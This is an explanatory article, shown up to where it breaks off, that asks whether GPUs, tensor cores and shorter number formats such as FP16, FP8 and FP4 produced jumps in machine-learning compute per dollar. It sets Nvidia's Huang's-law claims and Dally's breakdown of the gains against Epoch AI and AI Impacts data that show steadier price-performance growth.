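# Did GPUs, tensor cores and low-precision arithmetic cause jumps in machine-learning compute per dollar?

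## Number formats, matrix units and how a jump is measured

Machine-learning compute per dollar is the amount of arithmetic for training or running neural networks that one dollar buys. It has risen greatly since about 2009, when researchers began moving neural networks from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Chip designers later added matrix units, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Over the same years, users shortened the numbers they compute with from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and sometimes 4.

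Observers disagree about whether GPUs, tensor cores and low-precision arithmetic made compute per dollar jump. Some see a step change of ten times or more, while others see steady growth to which each new chip contributed its expected share. The answer may also depend on the unit. Operations per dollar can rise smoothly if only 32-bit operations are counted but jump if operations of any width are counted, because the operations counted get narrower over time. Judging between these views requires knowing what a chip does when it multiplies, why shorter numbers allow more operations per dollar, and how large a gain counts as a jump.

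### Operations and matrices

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed, but real programs achieve less. Price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price or, for rented chips, FLOP per dollar of rent.

Each artificial neuron takes a list of inputs, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, and adds up the products. Each input needs one multiplication and one addition, which engineers together call a multiply-add and count as two FLOP. A layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs therefore takes 2*mn* FLOP per example. Programs usually process many examples together. If the examples form the columns of a matrix X and the weights form a matrix W, the whole layer is one matrix multiplication, Y = WX.

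Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it takes about 33.6 million FLOP per example, while the simple function that follows is applied to only 4,096 numbers. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016), a paper on networks that use numbers of very few bits, describes the multiply-add as the key arithmetic operation of deep learning. A chip that is good only at bulk multiply-adds can therefore do most of the computation.

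### How a chip stores a number

A number format specifies how many bits a number occupies and what those bits mean. Floating-point formats resemble scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent (the power of two), and the rest hold the mantissa (or fraction), which places the number between one power of two and the next. Adding exponent bits increases the range of values a format can represent, while adding mantissa bits increases its precision.

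Nvidia, the main maker of GPUs for machine learning, illustrates this with the number 0.3952 in *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine*. This number equals 1.5808 × 2⁻². The exponent field stores the −2, and the mantissa stores the .5808 as closely as its bits allow. The leading 1 needs no bit, since every normal number has it. The table gives the nearest value each format can hold, calculated from the bit layouts.

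| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | 0.3952 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.39520001 | under 0.00001% |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.39526 | 0.02% |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.39453 | 0.2% |
| FP8, E4M3 variant | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.40625 | 2.8% |
| FP8, E5M2 variant | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.375 | 5.1% |
| INT8 | 8-bit whole number | 127 × scale | 0.39685 | 0.4% |
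| MXFP4 | 1 / 2 / 1, one scale per 32 numbers | 6 × scale | 0.375 | 5.1% |
| NVFP4 | 1 / 2 / 1, one scale per 16 numbers | 6 × scale | 0.40625 | 2.8% |

(The last three rows assume that 1.2 is the largest number in the group that shares the scale.)

FP16 and BF16 both take 16 bits and divide them differently. FP16 stores 0.3952 about ten times more accurately, but it stops at 65,504, so it cannot hold 100,000. BF16 has the range of FP32 and would store 100,000 as 99,840. Its steps are very coarse at that size. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* gives the example of 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048, which are consecutive BF16 numbers. Google designed BF16 for its own machine-learning chips. Wang and Kanwar (2019) write in *BFloat16* that the company chose the format because, in its experience, neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the mantissa.

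No single way of dividing 8 bits between exponent and mantissa suits every value in a network. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed two formats, E4M3 and E5M2, named after their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. They recommend E4M3 for weights and activations (the values that pass between layers), and E5M2 for gradients (the correction signals of training), which need more range. To extend E4M3's range, they dropped infinity and kept only one "not a number" pattern for each sign, instead of reserving the usual block of bit patterns for both. This raised its largest value from 240 to 448.

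INT8 holds only the whole numbers from −128 to 127, and software multiplies them by a scale to get real values. If the largest value in the group is 1.2, every step is 1.2/127, or about 0.0094. These even steps make INT8 more accurate than FP8 on 0.3952 but less accurate on small values. INT8 rounds 0.003 to zero, while E4M3 rounds it to 0.0039 even without a scale. This difference can matter in a real network. When Micikevicius and colleagues converted BERT Base, a language model, from 16 bits to 8 after training, its score on a question-answering test fell from 88.2 to 88.1 in E4M3 and to 76.9 in INT8. The INT8 loss depends heavily on the model, and was only about one point for the larger BERT model.

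Four bits leave room for very little. The FP4 layout can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, and that is all. Its largest value is only 12 times its smallest nonzero one, as *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) notes, and the numbers in a network vary by far more than that. The remedy is a scale that a small block of neighbouring numbers shares. Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, describe an open standard for this, in which 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale and the scale is always a power of two. MXFP4 is its 4-bit version, and the conversion goes as follows:

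1. Find the largest magnitude in the block, here 1.2, and round it down to a power of two, here 1.
2. Divide by 4, the highest power of two within the FP4 values. The result, 0.25, is the block's scale.
3. Divide every number by the scale and round to the nearest FP4 value. 0.3952 becomes 1.5808 and rounds to 1.5.
4. To read the number back, multiply by the scale: 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

The block's largest number fares worse. 1.2 becomes 4.8, rounds to 4 and comes back as 1.0, a loss of 17%.

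Nvidia's own variant, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and stores the scale in E4M3, so the scale can take values between powers of two. In the same example, the scale is about 0.203, 1.2 comes back as 1.22, and 0.3952 comes back as 0.406. E4M3 has a limited range, so NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the whole array. According to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the cost of memory is roughly proportional to the number of bits, so the scales add to that cost. *MXCode* (2026) calculates 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per number for MXFP4 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 for NVFP4. Nvidia's Blackwell generation of GPUs supports both formats, according to *M2XFP* (2026).

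When a block shares one scale, a single large number can make the small ones round to zero. If a 12 replaces the 1.2 in the block, the scale becomes 2 in either format. Then 0.3952 divided by 2 is about 0.2, which rounds to zero, as does every other small number in the block. *M2XFP* identifies this as a critical accuracy bottleneck for large language models at 4 bits, because a few outliers dominate many of the models' blocks.

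### Why short numbers are cheap

As in long multiplication on paper, a binary multiplier multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the rows, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. The relevant digits are the significand, which is the mantissa bits plus the implied leading 1. WikiChip gives the squares as 24² = 576 for FP32, 11² = 121 for FP16 and 8² = 64 for BF16. The same rule gives 16 for E4M3, 9 for E5M2 and 4 for FP4. Wang and Kanwar report close to these ratios for real multipliers, with a BF16 multiplier using about half the silicon of an FP16 multiplier and an eighth of that of an FP32 multiplier.

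The square rule overstates the saving for the chip as a whole. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* notes that for whole-number arithmetic an adder grows only in proportion to the number of bits, and chips often add in a wider format than they multiply in. Google's chips, for example, multiply in BF16 and add in FP32. Going from FP32 to FP16 makes the multiplier nearly five times smaller but only halves the data to store and move. A designer might reasonably hope for a gain between those two figures, depending on what else takes up the chip.

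Energy follows a similar pattern, which matters because power limits how fast a chip can run. The usual reference is *Computing's Energy Problem*, a 2014 conference address by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University. His rough figures, which *Quantized Neural Networks* reprints, are for 45-nanometre chips and are in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| Operation | Multiply | Add | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
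| 8-bit integer | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 16-bit floating point | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 32-bit integer | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 32-bit floating point | 3.7 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

By these figures, a 16-bit floating-point multiply-add uses a third of the energy of a 32-bit one, and an 8-bit integer multiply-add uses a twentieth.

Reading memory takes far more energy than arithmetic. Reading 64 bits takes 10 picojoules from a small 8-kilobyte cache on the chip, 100 from a one-megabyte cache, and 1,300 to 2,600 from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor. One DRAM read uses as much energy as roughly 280 to 570 FP32 multiply-adds. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) concludes that on-chip memory has to satisfy more than 99% of requests, or DRAM will dominate memory energy. Shorter formats also reduce the energy needed to read each number, in proportion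 to their length, because the same 64 bits hold two FP32 numbers, four 16-bit numbers or eight 8-bit ones.

Horowitz's figures are old, and both arithmetic and memory access have since become more energy-efficient. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 0.15 picojoules for an FP16 operation and about 5 picojoules per bit for DRAM, so fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 530 operations. With Horowitz's figures, the equivalent is roughly 430 to 870 operations, so the imbalance has hardly changed.

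Wang and Kanwar provide some evidence of how much smaller stored values alone can speed up a model. Google's chips already multiplied in BF16, whatever format the program used for storage. When Google's engineers also stored more of the values in BF16, their reference models ran 4% to 47% faster, with a geometric mean of 13.9%. This gain is useful but far smaller than the doubling that halving the number of bits might suggest.

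### What a matrix unit saves

Arithmetic accounts for only part of the energy an instruction uses. The processor must also fetch the instruction, decode it, read the inputs from registers (the small stores next to the arithmetic circuits) and write the result back. *Cloud TPU Codesign* (2019), a set of Google slides for the Hot Chips conference, draws on Horowitz's figures to point out that this overhead takes most of the energy of a matrix multiplication in conventional processors. Narrower arithmetic does little to reduce the overhead, since an instruction takes about as much work to decode whether it multiplies 32-bit or 8-bit numbers.

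A matrix unit spreads the overhead over many operations. Nvidia calls its matrix units tensor cores. According to *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, the basic step of a tensor core in the company's A100 GPU multiplies an 8-by-8 matrix by an 8-by-4 matrix and adds the result to a third matrix. This step performs 256 multiply-adds, or 512 FLOP, on 64 + 32 + 32 = 128 input numbers. A processor that did the multiply-adds one at a time would handle 256 instructions and read three numbers for each, or 768 in all.

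Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) takes the idea further. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes the chip as, in essence, a matrix multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory. The second and third generations have grids of 128 by 128 cells, called systolic arrays. Each cell holds one weight. Inputs enter at the edge and move from cell to cell. Each cell multiplies the incoming input by its weight, adds the product to a running total from its neighbour, and passes the new total on without returning it to a register. The slides give a rate of 16,384 operations per clock tick, or 32,768 FLOP if a multiply-add counts as two. Many cells reuse each input, so the energy used for arithmetic grows while the energy used for control hardly does.

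This saving does not depend on bit width, since a matrix unit could in principle work on 32-bit numbers, but matrix units and shorter number formats have mostly arrived together. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore records a number's bit length, its layout and the use of a matrix unit as separate properties. Comparing FP32 on ordinary GPU cores with FP16 on tensor cores changes both the number format and the unit that does the arithmetic. Epoch AI adds that Nvidia probably optimised its H100 GPU for the shorter formats, so the speed-ups on that chip do not come from shorter numbers alone.

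### Measuring a jump in years

A tenfold improvement would be startling in the speed of ships but ordinary in the price of memory chips, so AI Impacts, a research group that studied the history of technology for clues about AI, measures jumps in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, and subtracts the years that passed. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

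Computing trends grow by percentages, so the calculation needs logarithms:

jump in years = ln(new value / value the trend predicted) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

If the trend takes 17 years to grow tenfold, a tenfold gain over the prediction equals 17 years of progress. If the trend grows 30% a year, the same gain equals ln 10 / ln 1.3, or about 8.8 years. The gain therefore meets the ten-year threshold only under the slower trend.

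| Yearly growth of the earlier trend | Worth of a doubling | Worth of a tenfold gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (tenfold in 17 years) | 5.1 years | 17 years | 3.9 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 13.8 times |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 6.8 years | 28.9 times |

The formula compares the new value with the trend's prediction for the same date. For example, a chip might be ten times better than the best chip of four years earlier. A trend of 30% a year would have produced a factor of 2.9 in that time, so the jump is only 4.8 years of progress. Epoch AI made a rougher conversion of this kind when it estimated that the speed-up from narrow formats equalled 3 to 9 years of FP32 progress.

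Much therefore depends on the earlier trend, and AI Impacts has rules for choosing it:

- A point needs at least two earlier points before it can count as a jump.
- The trend is a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly follow some other curve, and doubtful cases go to the exponential.
- The growth rate is the average between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, with no fitted line. One unusually cheap or expensive product at either end can shift it.
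- After a single jump the old rate still applies. After two in a row, the researchers accept that a faster period has begun and start a new trend at the third point.

The last rule matters for chips because each generation may bring a further gain. A run of similar gains would show up as one or two jumps and then as a faster trend.

The measured size of a jump can depend on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. AI Impacts used the size of Royal Navy warships as a stand-in for that of all ships. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of its time if warship size grew exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it followed a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward a vertical line. The researchers therefore call a jump "robust" only when they judge that it clearly leaves the earlier trend.

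AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied the method to 38 trends and found a jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, so this proportion does not show how often technologies jump in general. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people regard as a breakthrough, fell short of a ten-year jump on the group's measure of error rates, though the earlier trend covered only two years of competition results.

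The choice of quantity can matter even more than the choice of curve. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. It found no clear sign that they were any more cost-effective than earlier explosives, though the evidence was weak.

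## The case for a step change

Nvidia is the most prominent advocate of the view that machine-learning compute took a leap. At the Computex trade show in Taipei in June 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed a 1,000-fold rise in AI compute in eight years, according to IoT World Today. His figures were 19 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) for the company's Pascal GPUs of 2016 and 20,000 TFLOP/s for its new Blackwell GPUs. That is a doubling about every ten months. Doubling every two years, the usual form of Moore's law, would have given a 16-fold gain.

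### Huang's law

Supporters call this pace Huang's law. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post by Merritt, credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name and a Wall Street Journal column with spreading it. Supporters value the gain because it changed what buyers could attempt. *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (The Next Platform, 2024) reports Huang's estimate that about 10,000 Blackwell GPUs could train GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion weights, in about ten days. The article estimates that CPU throughput would rise only 4 to 5 times in eight years.

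Huang extends the claim to cost. "Whenever we bring the computation high, the cost goes down," he said at Computex. He goes further in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of his March 2026 keynote at the company's GTC conference, arguing that Moore's law no longer brings large speed-ups and cost reductions, and that only hardware and software built for particular applications still can.

The two speeds in the Computex comparison are for different kinds of arithmetic. The 19 TFLOP/s is the FP16 speed of a P100, a Pascal chip without tensor cores. The 20,000 TFLOP/s is the FP4 speed of a B200, a Blackwell chip, and it assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the rated speed by letting tensor cores skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero. Without sparsity, Epoch AI lists the B200 at 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second. FP4 runs twice as fast as 8-bit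 arithmetic on this chip, so its FP4 speed without sparsity is about 9,000 TFLOP/s, less than half of Huang's figure.

### Dally's breakdown of the gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has divided a similar gain among its causes, expressed as factors that multiply together. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) counts a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, starting from the K20X GPU of 2012. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extends the comparison to the B200 and finds a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years.

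| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The largest factor is the number format. Dally applies the square rule for multipliers to energy in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk (2026), so each halving of the bits cuts the energy of an operation to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 8 takes two halvings, which gives a factor of 16. He says the step to 4 bits gives almost another factor of four, but his total of 32 includes only a factor of two for it.

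This reasoning concerns energy, and peak speed rises less. The H100's tensor cores perform about 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 and twice as many operations per second in INT8, where the square rule would suggest four times as many. Dally's factors therefore divide credit for the total gain among the changes, rather than measuring what each would have achieved on its own.

The gain from complex instructions is easier to check. In Dally's figures for a 45-nanometre process, instruction overhead on a GPU is about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiply-add needs only 1.5 picojoules, so almost all the energy goes into overhead. The tensor-core instruction of the V100, Nvidia's 2017 chip, performs 128 operations with 110 picojoules of arithmetic and the same 30 of overhead. Counting a multiply-add as two operations, total energy per operation falls from about 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold saving that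 is close to Dally's figure of 12.5.

Supporters of the step-change view emphasize how little manufacturing contributed. Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one over the twelve years. Dally credits this move with only a threefold improvement, judging by performance per watt, although the process names differ by a factor of seven. Designers achieved most of the remaining improvement by changing what the chip computes and how.

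The last factor is weaker. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment allows. Dally admits that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by calling the pair one GPU. He also puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250 times, a quarter of the gain in speed, which implies that a B200 draws about four times the power of a K20X.

Dally's chart includes the chips in between. The release years below come from Epoch AI, except the year for the Quadro RTX 8000's tensor-core figures, which are for the same 2018 chip.

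| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Gain over previous chip | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | – | FP32 |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 1.7 | FP32 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 3.1 | FP16 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 5.9 | FP16, tensor cores |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | 2.1 | INT8, tensor cores |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8 | INT8 with sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2 | FP8 or INT8 with sparsity |
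| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 5.0 | FP4 with sparsity, two dies |

Dally labels the vertical axis as INT8 operations, but the first chips on the chart compute in FP32 and the last in FP4. The V100 stands out most, with a nearly sixfold gain in a year. The other steps are also large, and most coincide with a new format or feature. On these figures, the 5,000-fold gain seems to have come in several large steps rather than one.

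### Why a specialised chip can leap ahead

John Hennessy and David Patterson, two leading computer architects, make a more general argument that does not depend on Nvidia's chips. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019) names domain-specific hardware, meaning chips tailored to one class of programs, among the innovations that will drive progress in computer architecture.

The argument for a step change begins with the slowdown of general-purpose processors. In the abstract of a 2018 talk for O'Reilly, the conference organiser, Patterson writes that performance once doubled every 18 months but had risen only 3% in the previous year. When CPUs improved that quickly, a specialised chip had little time to repay its design cost before an ordinary processor caught up. At 3% a year, even a modest lead lasts for many years, and an ordinary processor would take about 78 years to match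 a tenfold advantage.

Slides by Hennessy list the sources of such an advantage under the words "no magic":

- **Simpler parallelism.** A CPU has to guess which instructions will come next and keep many unrelated ones in order. A neural network applies the same operation to long rows of numbers, so a chip built for it can do without most of that control circuitry.
- **Better use of memory.** The program knows in advance which numbers it will need. It can load them ahead of time, where a CPU relies on a cache to guess.
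- **Less accuracy.** Scientific programs may need 64-bit numbers, while neural networks often work with 8 or 16 bits.

*Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that instruction overhead uses 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as an addition. A designer who removes most of this overhead can improve energy efficiency by a factor of ten or more without better transistors. Google claimed that its first TPU, a chip of this kind, had a seven-year lead.

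However, designers can remove each source of waste only once. Dally puts instruction overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, so eliminating it would save only about a tenth of the energy. Number formats can't shrink much further either, since going from 4 bits to 1 takes only two halvings. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) consider it implausible that gains from shorter numbers could continue, and describe specialisation as a path to faster chips "at least temporarily".

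Patterson and Dally are more optimistic. In his abstract for O'Reilly, Patterson predicts that machine-learning chips will improve even faster than the rate Moore originally predicted in 1965. Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware another ten times more efficient. Supporters can reasonably argue that one-off gains may keep arriving, as they did for twelve years, but each needs a new idea, and a tenfold gain is far smaller than the 1,250-fold gain Dally counts so far.

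### Epoch AI's comparison of formats

Data from Epoch AI, which does not sell chips, support the claim that the gains are large. Epoch AI fitted a separate growth line to peak speeds in each number format and compared each line with the one for FP32 on ordinary cores. On average, tensor-core FP16 was about 11 times faster than FP32, and INT8 was about 13 times faster. TF32, a 19-bit format that Nvidia designed for tensor cores, was about 6 times faster. According to Epoch AI, tensor cores and these formats together account for about half of the overall improvement in performance since the formats appeared.

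Epoch AI's most striking figure, a 59-fold speed-up for INT8 over FP32 on the H100, should be about 30-fold. Its own table lists about 2,000 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 67 trillion in FP32, a ratio of 30, and it reported the same ratio for this chip in 2023. The higher figure matches the H100's speed with sparsity, 4,000 trillion operations per second, divided by the same 67 trillion. Sparsity is a separate feature of the chip, unrelated to how many bits each number uses.

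On the H100, moving from FP32 on ordinary cores to TF32 on tensor cores raises peak speed about sevenfold. FP16 then doubles it, and INT8 doubles it again. The switch to tensor cores therefore seems to matter more than either later halving of bit width, although some of the sevenfold gain also comes from smaller multipliers, because TF32 has as few mantissa bits as FP16.

Epoch AI's analysis is independent, but it takes these speeds from manufacturers' specifications. In calculating its averages, Epoch AI also assumes that the growth lines for the different formats are nearly parallel, which it says has held so far. A level shift, meaning a one-time rise that leaves later growth at its old rate, should produce parallel lines. Moving to tensor-core FP16 takes a user to a line 11 times higher but no steeper.

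### What remains of the 1,000-fold gain

Dividing Huang's figure by its one-off factors gives a rough estimate of the underlying growth. The exact ratio of 20,000 to 19 is 1,053. The tensor-core factor is the V100's speed divided by the P100's in Dally's chart. The last column converts each factor into years of progress at the growth rate that remains after dividing out all the factors.

| Factor removed | Size | Gain that remains | Worth in years |
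|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | – |
| Sparsity | 2 | 527 | 2.3 |
| FP4 instead of FP16 | 4 | 132 | 4.6 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 | 66 | 2.3 |
| First tensor cores | about 6 | 11 | 6.0 |

An 11-fold gain over eight years is about 35% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Huang's original figure amounts to 139% a year. The Next Platform removed only the effect of the change in number format and got a 263-fold gain, or about 100% a year. Most of the difference between 263 and 11 comes from tensor cores, and the rest from sparsity and the second die.

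The 35% is only an estimate, because two of the factors are debatable. Dally's factor of 32 for the move from FP32 to FP4 implies a factor of 8 from FP16 to FP4. Using 8 instead of 4 would leave a gain of 5.5 times, or 24% a year. The factor of 6 for tensor cores is probably too high, because it includes all the other improvements between the P100 and the V100. Ordinary FP32 cores became about 1.5 times faster between those two chips, and reducing the tensor-core factor to 4 to allow for that would leave a gain of 16 times, or 42% a year. In either case, the remaining gain includes the effect of later and larger tensor cores, so it doesn't measure better manufacturing alone.

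Del Sozzo and colleagues find a higher rate using a different method. They object that Huang's law mixes number formats, which they say nearly doubles the estimate of progress. In their data on Nvidia's data-center GPUs, FP16 speed without sparsity doubled every 1.43 years, which would give a 48-fold increase over eight years. They count tensor cores as part of this trend, so their figure still includes the largest one-off factor in the table.

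The factors behind the step-change view are real and large. Together they multiply peak speed by about 96, equal to roughly 15 years of growth at 35% a year. But they arrived at different times, and none alone equals ten years of growth, the threshold at which AI Impacts calls a jump substantial. Extending Huang's law also requires new factors of similar size, because each of the old ones gave a one-time increase in speed and did not make the remaining trend steeper.

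These gains are all in speed per chip, and testing Huang's claim about cost also requires prices. The Next Platform estimates that the price of a GPU rose 7.5 times over the same eight years. The second die in a B200 is the clearest example of a gain that may not improve compute per dollar. It doubles the chip's speed, but if two dies cost twice as much as one, it adds nothing to FLOP/s per dollar.

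## The case for steady improvement

Researchers who divide speed by price and count only one kind of operation find no jump. On their charts, FLOP/s per dollar follows a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. The line has no obvious bend in 2012, when AlexNet drew attention to GPUs, or in 2017, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores. On this view, designers have always needed new ideas to sustain this growth, and tensor cores and low-precision number formats are only the latest.

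### GPU price-performance since 2006

In 2017, AI Impacts collected the peak FP32 speeds and launch prices of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, mostly from Wikipedia. Reading the trend off a chart by eye, it estimated that the best chips' FP32 speed per dollar had grown by a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year.

A second dataset produced a similar result. Passmark, a benchmarking site, lists the GPUs with the best measured performance for their price, and AI Impacts recovered old versions of the list from an internet archive. Near the top of the list, performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years. Neither dataset showed a slowdown between 2011 and 2017.

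AI Impacts warns that its data were poor. Its researchers often found errors because a result looked unbelievable, so the remaining errors probably favour results they found believable. Finding errors this way could also smooth out a real jump.

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI replaced the reading by eye with a regression on many more chips. They merged two datasets and dropped GPUs from before 2006, which predate general-purpose GPU computing and whose speeds they could not verify. That left 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of FP32 FLOP/s per dollar, then repeated the fit for smaller groups and for FP16.

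| Group | GPUs | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| GPUs common in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| Best value in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| GPUs with FP16 figures | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 35% |

The machine-learning GPUs seem to improve faster than the full set, but the difference is not statistically significant. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspect it arose because laboratories started buying better GPUs. The older chips in this group offered middling value for their time, while the latest are among the best. The growth rates for FP16 and FP32 also do not differ significantly, although AI Impacts found much faster progress for one kind of FP16 operation in 2019, using nine data points. The best-value group most closely matches what AI Impacts measured in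 2017, and its growth rate of 26% a year agrees with the top of the range AI Impacts found then.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu conclude that a doubling time below two years or above three is implausible. Huang's law, which they take in its older form of a 25-fold gain every five years, would require a doubling every 1.08 years. A year later, Epoch AI described growth in FP32 speed as regular over nearly two decades and estimated that the price-performance of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 2.1 years.

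Some apparent confirmation reuses the same data. For example, the Our World in Data chart *GPU computational performance per dollar*, by Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), adapts Epoch AI's figures. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on software for simulating matter around black holes, separately estimates that GPU floating-point speed grew 40% a year from 2006 to 2023 (2^(0.49*t*), with *t* in years). This estimate does not account for price.

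### More recent figures

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 180 accelerators, which are chips built for one class of work, such as GPUs and TPUs. It estimates from these data that 16-bit speed has grown 36% a year and 32-bit speed at a similar rate. When Epoch AI announced the database, which then had just over 100 chips, it estimated that raw speed had grown only about 20% a year, so the estimate depends a good deal on which chips and number formats are included.

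The 16-bit series also mixes speeds from ordinary cores and tensor cores. It lists the H100 at 130 TFLOP/s, its speed on ordinary cores, and the B200 at 2,200 TFLOP/s, its speed on tensor cores. The B200 therefore appears 17 times as fast, but it is only 2.2 times as fast when both chips use tensor cores. Some of the 36% may come from the switch to tensor cores, which a single-format trend is supposed to exclude.

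The older price-performance figure comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusts for inflation, so the price per GPU includes a share of the cost of the surrounding equipment.

Epoch AI has since published a higher figure of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives as the current rate. The rise from 30% to 49% does not establish that progress accelerated, because the two figures were calculated differently. The new calculation uses the price of the chip without the server and gives more weight to chips on which buyers spent more. It also multiplies each chip's operations per second by their length in bits, so a chip that runs twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16 scores the same in both formats. Speed gained from tensor cores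 still counts in full.

Even this measure did not rise smoothly. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. This acceleration was small for a technological jump. In Epoch AI's data, the first Blackwell product, the GB200, offered 2.15 times as much performance per dollar in late 2024 as the H100 had in early 2023. Growth of 30% a year would have multiplied it by 1.58 over those seven quarters. By AI Impacts' formula, the GB200 was a little more than one year ahead of that trend.

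The best evidence for steady improvement comes from a longer comparison. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 of 2025 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016 in bit-weighted operations but costs 5.5 times as much, which makes it 37 times more cost-effective. The period includes the first tensor cores and the moves to FP8 and FP4. At 33% a year, the average for all GPUs in the 2022 study, cost-effectiveness would have grown by a factor of about 14. The actual gain was 2.6 times that, equivalent to 3.4 extra years of progress over more than nine years. Huang's much larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, does not account for price or the length of the numbers.

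Data on whole computer systems also suggest steady improvement. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year. These rates imply that performance per dollar grew about 26% a year.

### Better transistors or better designs

If most progress comes from transistors, which improve a little with each manufacturing process, steady growth is what one would expect. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to measure how much of it does. They split the improvement between two chips into two factors:

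total gain = gain from better transistors × gain from specialization

To estimate how much of the gain in chip performance comes from physical improvements, Fuchs and Wentzlaff built a model from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. It predicts how much computing a chip should allow, given its manufacturing process, its size or number of transistors, its clock speed and its power limit. They then divided the measured gain by the predicted one. The quotient, which they call the chip specialization return, covers everything else, including circuit design, software and algorithms. In one comparison of Bitcoin-mining chips, performance rose by a factor of 510, and the model attributed a factor of 307 to transistors, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for specialization.

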